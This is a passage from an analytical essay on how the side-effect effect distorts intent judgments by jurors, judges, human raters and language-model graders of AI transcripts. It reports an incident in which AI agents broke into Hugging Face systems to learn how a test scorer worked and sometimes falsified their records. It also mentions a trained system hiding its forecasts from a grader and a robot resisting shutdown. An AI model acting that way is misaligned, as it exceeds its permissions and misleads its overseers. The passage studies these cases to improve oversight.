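Most of this research is American, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Justin Levinson gave students in Beijing and at two American universities stories about defendants whose state of mind was ambiguous. On average, the Chinese students attributed more culpable states of mind to the defendants than the American students did, and they were more likely to convict for attempted murder and for assault. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mental states*, a review of when mental states matter to moral judgment, that the weight given to them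 varies between cultures and legal regimes, and depends on whether people are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. In strict liability offences, for example, the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind for at least part of the crime.

### When people treat knowledge as intent

Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012), in *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, asked how much knowledge people think is enough for intent. Their stories were loosely based on an Oklahoma case in which a worker was electrocuted during an emergency repair. The researchers varied how much his employer knew about the danger. According to Ginther and colleagues, people deciding on the employer's liability treated the injury as intentional if the employer had caused it knowingly or even just recklessly.

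In a further experiment, the chance of injury ranged from 3% to 100%. Of those who read the reckless version, 35% said the employer had acted intentionally even when the chance was only 3%. This goes well beyond treating knowledge as intent, because a 3% chance is far from practical certainty. Some may have meant that he intentionally took the risk, not that he intentionally injured the worker.

People's judgments also depended on whether the employer knew when the injury would happen, but not on whether he knew which member of a small group would be injured. They called the injury intentional only if he knew how it would happen. They might therefore be less harsh towards an employer who knows only from statistics that some of his workers will get hurt.

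### Professional judges

If jurors confuse knowledge with intent, leaving these decisions to professional judges may not help, because judges can show the side-effect effect too. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde studied judges in France, where professionals decide nearly all criminal trials. They gave both versions of the chairman case, in random order, to 36 judges with an average of almost 17 years' experience. Of these judges, 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said he helped it intentionally.

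Among judges who read the harm story first, 84% called the harm intentional, while 6% of those who read the help story first called the help intentional. This 78-point gap is larger than in Knobe's first experiment, but with fewer than 20 judges per story, it could plausibly be 20 points smaller. A study of 59 French lawyers found a narrower gap, with 59% calling the harm intentional and 21% the help. Legal training evidently does not remove the effect, but these samples are too small to show whether judges are more susceptible than lawyers.

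In their second experiment, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tested whether judges see worse harms as more intentional. Another 32 judges read about the mayor of a beach town who approves a new road, saying that he doesn't care at all about the environment. In one version, the building work disturbs the animals in the area, but everything later returns to normal. In the other, the animals die. The judges' agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment averaged 3.3 out of 7 when the damage was temporary and 5.2 when the animals died.

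The mayor foresees the harm in both versions, so its severity should not affect his state of mind under any of the legal definitions. The difference is also hard to explain by saying that he breaks a norm in only one version. A moving default could explain it, because people may think anyone should oppose killing animals more strongly than disturbing them.

But the judges may have disagreed about whether the mayor harmed the environment at all. If everything goes back to normal, a judge could reject the statement because of "harmed" rather than "intentionally". A better test would compare two outcomes that everyone would call harmful.

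Neither experiment shows how these judges would decide a case. About two-thirds of those contacted did not complete the questionnaire, and those who did were not told to answer as they would in court. A judge could use "intentionally" in its everyday sense when answering a survey but apply the legal definition when deciding a case. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde suggest testing whether judges answer differently when asked to decide as a court would.

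### Should the law correct this judgment?

Malle and Nelson want legislators to use ordinary concepts of the mind wherever people apply them consistently. They argue that jurors will have trouble replacing their own concept of intention with a slightly different legal one, and that courts seem unfair when their verdicts conflict with ordinary moral judgments. Kobick and the philosopher Antony Duff have suggested ways to bring the law closer to how people judge side effects.

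This proposal depends on people sharing a concept, and they disagree even about the chairman. If 82% of potential jurors would call a foreseen harm intentional, as in Knobe's first experiment, only about one in eleven randomly chosen juries of twelve would be unanimous about it before discussing the case. Without a common definition, the verdict could depend on how the jurors in a particular case understand "intentional".

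Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that if worse damage made an act more intentional, whether someone broke a vase intentionally could depend on how much the vase was worth. If the severity of the harm makes jurors more likely to find that a defendant acted intentionally, it can count against him twice, because a court can also take it into account when deciding the sentence.

One defence of the ordinary judgment is that someone who knowingly causes serious harm and doesn't care shows a disregard for other people that the law also treats as blameworthy. That is why murder can include knowing or extremely callous killings. This is a reason for the law to make knowledge or indifference sufficient for conviction when they are blameworthy enough. But jurors still shouldn't find purpose where there was none, especially when a legislature has deliberately limited a crime to people who aim at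 the result.

So jury instructions should correct the ordinary judgment when an offence requires purpose. If many people think the law lets too many knowing offenders go free, a legislature can extend the offence to cover knowledge. That change is public and applies to every defendant, whereas a jury that stretches the meaning of "intentionally" changes the law for only one defendant.

### How far do instructions change answers?

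It is less clear that instructions can do this. Malle and Nelson are doubtful, partly because giving people a definition in Malle and Knobe's rating study made no difference to how much they agreed with one another. But that definition was close to what most people already mean by "intentionally", so the study did not test whether people can adopt a meaning that conflicts with their own. Malle and Nelson also cite V. L. Smith's 1993 experiments, which suggest that jurors keep their ordinary concepts after learning the legal ones.

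They propose several ways to keep blame from affecting judgments of intention. Jurors could express their anger before they consider intention, or a court could use separate juries for the two questions. A pilot study tested separate judgments with a story about a man who fires a gun for a $100 prize and hits either a bull's-eye or a horse chained to a post. Seven people judged only blame, and their ratings averaged 1.6 for the bull's-eye and 4.4 for the horse on a scale from 0 to 7. Another seven judged only intention, and their average ratings were almost the same for both outcomes (2.3 and 2.4).

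Only seven people judged intention, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It was also about hitting a target rather than causing a side effect. The evidence about the chairman is less encouraging, because people still call the harm intentional both after they have blamed him and when nobody has asked them about blame.

The studies by Shen, Ginther and their colleagues suggest that definitions help most when people have to match clearly described facts to a category, and that they do little to change what people think deserves punishment. A direct test for side effects would give one group the harm story with Pennsylvania's definition of "intentionally" and another group the same story without it. If the definition works, far fewer people in the first group should say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Researchers should also ask whether profit was his only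 aim, to check that people who still say yes have understood the story.

In the meantime, it is safer not to give "intentionally" a technical meaning. Malle and Nelson recommend giving legal concepts clearly different names when they differ from ordinary ones. A court could ask jurors whether the defendant was trying to cause the result and, separately, whether he was practically certain that it would follow. A juror who thinks the defendant knew the harm would follow but wasn't trying to cause it could then say so without making it sound like an accident. These questions would probably reduce the influence of moral judgment but not remove it, because people are also more willing to say that the chairman wanted or knew about a bad side effect than a good one.

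## What do human raters measure when they judge whether an AI system meant an outcome?

Like jurors, people who review the behaviour of AI systems have to judge intent. A rater may have to read a transcript, the record of what a system wrote and did during a task, and mark it for deception or sabotage. A false statement is deception only if the system meant to mislead someone, and deleting a file is sabotage only if the system meant to do damage. Staff who log incidents have to separate errors from misconduct, and investigators of serious incidents usually try to establish a motive. All of them produce intent labels, which are recorded judgments of whether an AI system or a person meant an outcome.

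Developers can use intent labels to train another model to label transcripts, or to decide whether a system is safe to release. If raters judge AI systems the way most people judge the chairman, these labels partly measure how good or bad the outcome was.

### Inferring a motive

Inferring a motive can require a lot of evidence, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are language models that can act on a computer by themselves, could exploit security flaws. Hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how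 the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

They based this on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. In that reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside the assigned task, but also as useful to the other agents. Few raters have this much evidence. We know the chairman's reasoning only from what he says to the vice-president.

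The evidence still had limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". A small part of the agents' activity was missing, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had falsified part of the record. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its actions.

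METR concluded that the agents' goal was to fool the scorer. The break-in was a means to that goal, and any disruption at Hugging Face was a side effect. If a rater were asked only whether the agents harmed Hugging Face intentionally, we couldn't tell from a "yes" whether she chose it because they broke in on purpose, because they could foresee the disruption, or because she thought the whole episode was outrageous.

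METR recommends that investigators ask more specific questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*: how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it took active steps to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, which they can do without deciding whether the agent meant any harm.

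### Do people show the effect when a robot acts?

Raters will probably answer questions about an AI system's intentions whether or not it has any. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even experts tend to describe AI systems in terms of intentions. It argues that fluent language can give the impression of a mind even to someone who knows that a computer produced it.

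The most direct test of the side-effect effect is Kegel and Ghanem's *You Did That on Purpose!* (2024), which compared judgments about a human, an android and a humanoid robot. A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, while an android is built to look like one. Participants showed the effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot. Kegel and Ghanem suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

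This is a reasonable guess, but finding an effect for one robot and not the other doesn't establish that people judge them differently, which would require comparing the sizes of the two gaps. It is also unclear what the result implies for a system that writes like a person but has no body. Kegel and Ghanem tested existing explanations of the side-effect effect, and none accounted for the android result.

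The wording of the story may matter as much as the robot's appearance. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments with stories about humans and robots. In stories that described the agent's state of mind, people rated a human's action as more intentional when its consequences were bad, but the consequences made no difference to how intentional a robot's action seemed. People still held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones.

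The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about moral responsibility. People rated actions with *good* consequences as more intentional, for both robots and humans. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people choose a charitable explanation when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. Because the question about responsibility also changed, the missing descriptions may not fully explain the reversal.

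If they are right, intent labels could be biased in either direction. Raters might call harm more intentional than help in transcripts that contain a statement as plain as the chairman's, but less intentional in the many transcripts where the system never mentions the side effect.

Other studies compare robots with humans without asking about side effects. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman and colleagues, 2017) found no overall difference in how intentional people judged the behaviour of each to be. But people rated good behaviour as more intentional in the human and, in three out of four cases, bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi report that people often explain a robot's mistakes as deliberate choices, though nobody yet knows whether this depends on how human the robot looks. This tendency is a particular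 worry for staff who have to separate errors from misconduct.

### Blame, knowledge and desire

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked separate questions about what an agent knew and what it wanted. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot equipped with AI, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions, a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill. In the others, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. The analysis covered 513 people, each of whom read one version.

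When the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants agreed on average that he knew he would pollute the groundwater but disagreed that he wanted to, whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. They did not seem to mean "knew" as a figure of speech for the robot, since they were no more inclined to replace it with a weaker phrase such as "had information" than they were for the employee.

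When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047) and needs replication. Stuart and Kneer suggest in an earlier version of the paper that people may look for a human to hold responsible after real harm. They warn that a robot that learned from people's blame could come to prefer situations in which it is more likely to harm someone.

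The story compares harm with a lucky escape, so it doesn't test the side-effect effect. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) has a similar limit, because it compares an immoral act with a neutral one. People attributed more "negative moral agency" to a chatbot after the immoral act (4.5 on average) than after the neutral one (2.6). The difference was larger for a human (5.3 compared with 2.7).

### When a group acts

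The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so a rater might want to label what the group did. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) tested how people judge groups by replacing the chairman with a company's board. The study had 65 participants. Among those who read the harm story, 97% agreed that the board harmed the environment intentionally, while 21% of those who read the help story agreed that it helped intentionally.

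In that story the board says "we don't care", so people may have been judging each member as they would judge the chairman. A further experiment with 102 people used a story in which every board member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the board adopted it anyway in the interests of the company and its shareholders. 76% called the harm intentional and 23% called the help intentional. A rater could similarly decide that a group of AI agents meant to do harm when no single agent's transcript supports that judgment.

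### An AI system and its user

When an AI system causes harm, people may also have to judge how much its user contributed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI system higher than the user for causing the losses (80.4 compared with 42.2), blame (78.4 compared with 45.0), and ability to foresee the outcome (67.9 compared with 38.1).

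A second study varied how much the AI system decided for itself:

| Who chose what | AI system as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chose to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User chose to make money, AI system chose to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI system chose both, to gain influence | 78.1 | 48.0 |

People blamed the hacking mainly on whoever had decided on it. But they rated the AI system almost the same whether it was carrying out the user's harmless request or pursuing power of its own. Someone investigating a real incident would consider these cases very different, so asking raters how much the system caused an outcome is a poor substitute for asking about its aim.

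Neither study had a help condition, so the studies can't show whether people would also name the AI system as the main cause if it had surprised its user by doing good. In addition, hacking the accounts was a means of making money, not a side effect.

### What a classifier learns from the labels

The side-effect effect could distort intent labels. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 harmful and 1,000 helpful side effects, all of which it foresees and none of which affects what it does. Raters then label the harmful and helpful side effects as intentional at the rates found in Knobe's first experiment.

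| Side effects | Labelled intentional | Actually aimed at | Actually foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 820 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 helpful | 230 | 0 | 1,000 |

A developer now uses these 2,000 cases to train a classifier, a model that learns to predict the raters' labels. The system's foresight and indifference are the same in every case, so only the outcome helps predict which cases raters will call intentional, and it helps a lot. A classifier that labels every harmful side effect intentional and every helpful one unintentional matches the raters' labels in 820 + 770 = 1,590 cases, or 79.5%. A classifier that ignored the outcome could do no better than labeling every case intentional, which would match only 52.5%.

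The classifier has learned to detect harm. Testing it on new cases labeled by similar raters wouldn't reveal this, because its answers would again match about 80% of the labels. But it is wrong about all 1,000 harmful cases if "intentional" means that the system aimed at the outcome, and about all 1,000 helpful ones if it means that the system foresaw the outcome.

Adding raters makes this worse. If five people label each case independently, the majority will label about 956 of the harmful side effects and 84 of the helpful ones "intentional". A majority vote corrects occasional odd answers, but it exaggerates any bias that most raters share.

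The classifier could also make the same system look dangerous in one job and safe in another, even though the system is equally indifferent to side effects in both. If nine out of ten side effects are harmful in the first job and one out of ten in the second, the classifier will label 90% of the side effects as intended in the first and 10% in the second.

These numbers are only an illustration, because they come from people judging a chairman, and the experiments on robots suggest that the gap for AI systems could be smaller or even reversed. Real transcripts also include cases where a system does aim at the outcome, and a classifier could learn something useful from those. No published study seems to have compared raters' intent labels for matched harmful and helpful transcripts from an AI system, so the size of the problem is unknown. Language models used as raters may have the same problem,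 since *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in some of them.

### Asking better questions

The most promising remedy is to ask raters three questions instead of a single one about intention. Was the system trying to bring about the outcome? Did it expect the outcome? Did it accept the outcome, meaning that it expected the outcome and went ahead without changing its plan? In the illustration, the correct answers are no, yes and yes for all 2,000 side effects, harmful or helpful.

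The question about trying has to cover means as well as goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which proposes a formal definition of intention for AI systems, discusses a robot that has to fetch coffee. To do so, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. Staying switched on is only a means of fetching the coffee, but a rater should still say that the robot was trying to stay on, because its plan depends on it.

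Stuart and Kneer's results suggest that raters can judge what a robot knew separately from what it wanted. Their participants agreed that the robot knew about the pollution but did not conclude that it wanted to pollute, and whether anyone fell ill had no significant overall effect on either answer. As with jurors, though, asking separate questions would probably reduce the bias without removing it.

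Researchers can sometimes test whether a system was trying to bring about an outcome, which is better than asking for an opinion. As the drilling example suggests, they can often run the task again, block the outcome and see whether the system finds another way to bring it about. This requires access to the system, which METR did not have for the main model in the Hugging Face case.

Another option is to show raters the transcript only up to the point where the system acts. Hiding the outcome would keep good or bad luck from affecting their answers, but it would not remove the side-effect effect, because the transcript may already contain a forecast of the outcome, as the chairman's story does. Replacing the forecast with neutral wording, such as "this will have effect X", would hide more, but raters would find it harder to judge whether the system had ignored a reason to stop.

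Asking one group about blame and another about intention is less useful. Michael and Szigeti did this with the company board because they worried that answering one question would bias the answer to the other. People asked only about intention still showed a gap of 76 points.

Matched transcripts are better for measuring the bias than for correcting it. A researcher can take a transcript in which a system causes a harmful side effect, write a version in which the side effect is helpful, and give the two versions to different raters. A gap as large as Knobe's would show up with about a dozen ratings of each version. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap would take about 400 ratings of each version. A developer could also train a classifier on both versions with the same label, so that the outcome no longer helps it predict the label.

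But someone still has to decide what that label should be. The gap alone doesn't show whether raters call harm intentional too often or call help intentional too rarely. Some of the gap may be reasonable, if raters infer the system's attitude from its willingness to do harm.

A written definition can settle which label is correct. *The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects, but it also describes a broader "indirect intent", which resembles oblique intention in law. None of the 2,000 side effects in the illustration is intentional under the narrower definition, but all of them are under the broader one if the system was almost certain of each. Either definition would make the labels consistent if raters followed it, but research on jurors gives little reason to think that a definition alone will change how people judge.

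Definitions also help less if the material biases raters before they reach the question. Raters often work from a summary, which may say that a system "decided to hide" an error when the transcript shows only that it didn't mention the error. O'Reilly and colleagues' results changed considerably when they reworded their stories, so a summary should describe what the system wrote and did, and leave any inference about its state of mind to the rater.

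I would give raters three defined questions and the original transcript, and use a sample of matched versions to measure how much bias remains.

### Should harm count for more?

One might object that a bias towards harm is useful. Harmful side effects matter more than helpful ones, so it may be fine for raters and classifiers to flag more of them. Wrongly accusing an AI system of meaning harm is also less serious than wrongly convicting a person, and missing a system that does mean harm could be disastrous.

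Harm deserves more attention, but raters can record its severity in a separate answer. A developer can then investigate every severe harm first, whatever the raters say about intention. If the intent label also reflects severity, nobody can tell whether a high score means the system was trying to do damage or did a lot of damage while trying to do something else. These problems need different solutions, because a system that aims at harm has the wrong goal, while an indifferent system may have a harmless goal but give too little weight to everything else.

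Combining the two also hides useful warnings. In the illustration, raters call 770 of the helpful side effects unintentional, and a developer who looks only at the label would probably ignore them. But the system was as indifferent in those cases as in the harmful ones, so each was a chance to notice the indifference before it could do serious damage in another setting.

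## Do language models show the same asymmetry when they judge intent?

AI systems produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers often have another language model grade them. METR's investigators similarly left much of their analysis to AI agents. A grader's answers can affect which behaviour a developer rewards in training and whether a system passes a safety test. If the grader uses "intentionally" as most people do in the chairman case, the side-effect effect will influence both decisions.

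A grader looking for deception has to decide what an AI system believes and intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this can be harder than with people or animals, because a change of context can easily alter what a model seems to believe, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When a transcript can be read in several ways, the outcome may influence the grader's answer more.

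### The chairman case in 2023

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports one of the first tests, which gave GPT-3.5 each version of the chairman case 520 times. The model chose "a lot of blame" every time for the harm and "a lot of praise" over 99% of the time for the help. The answers varied too little for the planned analysis. They also concerned blame and praise, so they can't show whether the model would call only the harm intentional.

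When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the model still assigned the most blame in 94% of its answers about blame, but it now assigned no praise in 96% of its answers about praise. Its answers about praise evidently depended on which option came last.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, asked four language models about intention and collected 100 responses from each. The models rated blame or praise before judging intent, as Knobe's participants had. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always answered that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and never that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2 Chat 70b showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

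The gap was 100 percentage points for three of the models, compared with 59 in Knobe's experiment. This doesn't mean that they treat harm and help more differently than a typical person does. A model gives each answer a score and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. If "yes" scores *d* points more than "no", the odds of "yes" are e^(*d*/*T*) to 1, where *T* is a setting called temperature. With a lead of 5 points and a temperature of 1, the model outputs "yes" 99.3% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.2, as Almeida and colleagues did for GPT-4, would lower this only to 98.5%.

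A hundred responses from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than a survey of a hundred people. A model that always gave the most common human answer would produce 100% and 0% where Knobe found 82% and 23%. The models may also have learned that answer directly, because researchers had been writing about the chairman for twenty years and the training data probably included some of their papers.

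### Before and after finetuning

Less famous stories make a better test. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bianca Raimondi, Daniela Dalbagno and Maurizio Gabbrielli used 80 short stories from Ngo and colleagues' research, 40 with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' deaths.

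The researchers compared a pretrained and a finetuned version of each model. A pretrained model has only learned to predict the next piece of text. Finetuning trains it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people want. Each version rated every story 283 times, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15. The table gives the average ratings and each model's size in billions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

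| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Gap | Finetuned: harm | Finetuned: help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
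| Gemma, 27 billion | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap between harm and help ratings was much wider after finetuning in all six models. But help ratings also rose in five of them, and four finetuned models rated help above the midpoint of the scale. These four tend to call any foreseen side effect intentional, as Bentham's account does, although they still rate harm higher.

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that larger models show a stronger effect because they are better at learning abstract moral ideas. The effect grows with size among the Gemma models, but it is almost the same in the two Llama models.

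The researchers also say that models often amplify human biases, but only the two larger Gemma models exceed the human gap of 3.15 used for comparison. The human figure comes from 22 people who judged 20 of the 80 stories, so the difference between models and people could be due to the stories or the small sample. The researchers treat the comparison as a rough guide. All six models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so their exact gaps are weak evidence about the systems that developers now use as graders.

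### Does finetuning create the asymmetry?

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning is the main cause of the asymmetry. They think that during pretraining a model learns which words occur together but is not pushed towards consistent moral judgments, and that finetuning then brings out an asymmetry latent in the text.

However, the pretrained models may not have been judging intention. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and almost any number is a plausible continuation of "Answer:". A model that ignored the story and picked each number from 0 to 10 equally often would average 5 for both harm and help. The pretrained averages in the table lie between 3.5 and 5.6, so a small gap between harm and help could mean that the model judged them alike or that it hardly responded to the story.

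A simple check would be to ask the pretrained models about a man who kills someone on purpose and another who kills someone by accident, but Raimondi and colleagues do not report one. If the models also rated these two men about the same, the lack of a gap for side effects would be uninformative.

*The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"* (2026), a conference abstract with preliminary results, reports that "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times in a large collection of American English, mostly describing things like violence, deception and theft. Fewer than 10% of its uses are positive. According to *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026), language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. We should therefore expect a pretrained model to give "intentionally harmed" a higher probability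 than "intentionally helped". It is surprising that the pretrained models showed so little asymmetry, unless the prompt failed to bring it out.

The abstract proposes that the same habit of language explains why people call only the harm intentional. This could be part of the explanation, but it wouldn't explain the similar asymmetry for "knew". The habit could also result from how people judge side effects, rather than cause those judgments.

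Three of the pretrained models showed a small gap in the usual direction, between 0.24 and 0.51 points. With 283 ratings of each story, gaps of this size are unlikely to come from random sampling alone. Finetuning therefore seems to have strengthened or revealed an asymmetry already present in these models.

It is also unclear which part of finetuning is responsible. Supervised finetuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Preference training teaches it to produce answers that people, or models used in their place, prefer to others. Supervised finetuning might simply teach the model to answer the question, which reveals an asymmetry it had already learned from its original training text. Preference training might increase the asymmetry by rewarding answers that condemn harm. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the same model after each stage, which Raimondi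 and colleagues leave for future work.

Finetuning seems to affect other moral judgments as well. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, and most were also biased towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call, and also say no when asked whether to stay on it. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without finetuning and concluded that both biases probably come from finetuning models to be chatbots.

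They did not test the side-effect effect, but a bias towards "no" matters for any grader that answers yes-or-no questions. Such a grader could answer "no" when asked whether a system meant to delete a file, and "no" again when asked whether the deletion was an accident. Even a small change in format can affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Raimondi and colleagues used the same prompt throughout to keep the conditions comparable, so we don't know how much the gaps they found depend on its wording.

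### What happens when part of the finetuning is undone

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in a finetuned model the asymmetry arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing numbers called activations to the next. The researchers used a method called layer patching, in which they gave the same story to the pretrained and finetuned versions of a model. They then replaced the finetuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's, let the remaining finetuned layers complete the answer, and recorded the rating. They repeated this for every layer.

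Patching the single most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. The researchers take this as evidence that the asymmetry is located in a small set of layers and that they can remove it without retraining the model.

The test shows that the asymmetry depends on activations that finetuning has changed, but it gives weaker evidence that the asymmetry arises in particular layers. In the published procedure, the pretrained model does all the processing up to the chosen layer, so patching at layer 11 removes the effects of finetuning on all of the first 11 layers. The asymmetry could have built up gradually across them.

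A gap of zero also doesn't show that the patched model judges intention well, because a model that gave every story the same rating would have no gap either. On four general tests, the patched models' average scores fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Mistral's score fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained model's 43%. Gains on other tests offset this loss in the average. Patching seems to have removed other effects of finetuning along with the moral asymmetry.

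The researchers also compared activations for harmful and helpful stories. The activations differed strongly in the middle and later layers of the finetuned models but hardly at all in the pretrained models. A difference in activations is not in itself a sign of bias, because an unbiased judge would also have to register that babies die in Bill's story. The small difference in the pretrained models fits the suspicion that they were barely responding to the stories.

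### Newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly addressed other questions. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models act as participants in 12 classic studies, including Knobe's two experiments on side effects. They measured whether the models' answers supported the same conclusions as people's and whether the effects were the same size. A model with a 100-point gap for the chairman would do well on the first measure but worse on the second. Across all 12 studies, agreement with people was limited and inconsistent, and larger models were not reliably better. These overall results don't show how the models judged the chairman.

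Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame people in various stories deserved. The models' answers did not fully agree with those of two psychology experts, though larger models agreed more. This need not conflict with the findings of Liu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which both experts agreed, so each question had a single expected answer. A simulated experiment also has to reproduce the disagreements between people.

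Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features such as deliberate action and foresight in a model's activations. When they shifted the activations to strengthen or weaken some of these features, the model's judgments of responsibility and blame changed as theories of human judgment predict. The study can't test the side-effect effect because all the outcomes in its stories are bad. With matched stories about help, researchers could use the same method to see whether a good outcome weakens the model's representation of foresight or only changes how the model uses it to answer.

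Nobody seems to have published a test of the side-effect effect in a current model working as a grader.

### When is matching people a fault?

A model that researchers use to predict how people will answer a survey should show the side-effect effect. GPT-4's answers about the chairman were too uniform for this purpose, because a good simulation would also include the minority who disagree.

For legal questions, a model should apply the relevant law's definition of intent, even if most people use the word differently. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) makes the related argument that, because judgments of intent affect who is held to account, we may want models to judge intent more objectively than people do, without being biased by whether the outcome was morally good or bad.

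When a language model grades transcripts, sharing people's asymmetry is usually a fault. Suppose a grader judged an AI system's side effects as GPT-4 judged the chairman's, calling all the harmful ones intentional and none of the helpful ones. If a developer used these labels in training, the system would lose reward for harm it foresaw but never for indifference that happened to do good. It might also learn to leave its predictions of side effects out of its written reasoning, because the grader would then have less evidence of intent.

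A better instruction would give the grader a test that does not mention good or bad. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes one, based on the formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The grader asks whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever the agent did. If the holes in the wall were guaranteed, the woman would not need to drill, so she makes them intentionally. If her neighbour were certain to wake anyway, she would still drill to put up the shelf, so she does not wake him intentionally. The chairman would start his programme even if the harm or help to the environment were guaranteed, so by this test he causes neither intentionally.

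A grader could still apply this test unevenly, since it has to guess what the system would have done. Developers should therefore measure the gap, but a small gap doesn't show that a model grades well. Dentella and colleagues warn that models with less cognitive bias don't necessarily make better decisions. The pretrained models, for example, had the smallest gaps but would probably be the worst graders.

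A proper test would include both outcomes a system was aiming for and side effects, with harmful and helpful versions of each. A grader using the narrow definition should answer yes for every outcome the system was aiming for and no for every side effect, whether the result is good or bad. The developer should also reword the questions and reverse the order of the options to check that the answers don't depend on the format.

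## Can intent alignment be neutral about values if ordinary talk of intention is not?

Raters and graders judge a system's intentions after it has acted, but intention also appears in an influential account of what developers should try to build. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The operator is the system's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts.

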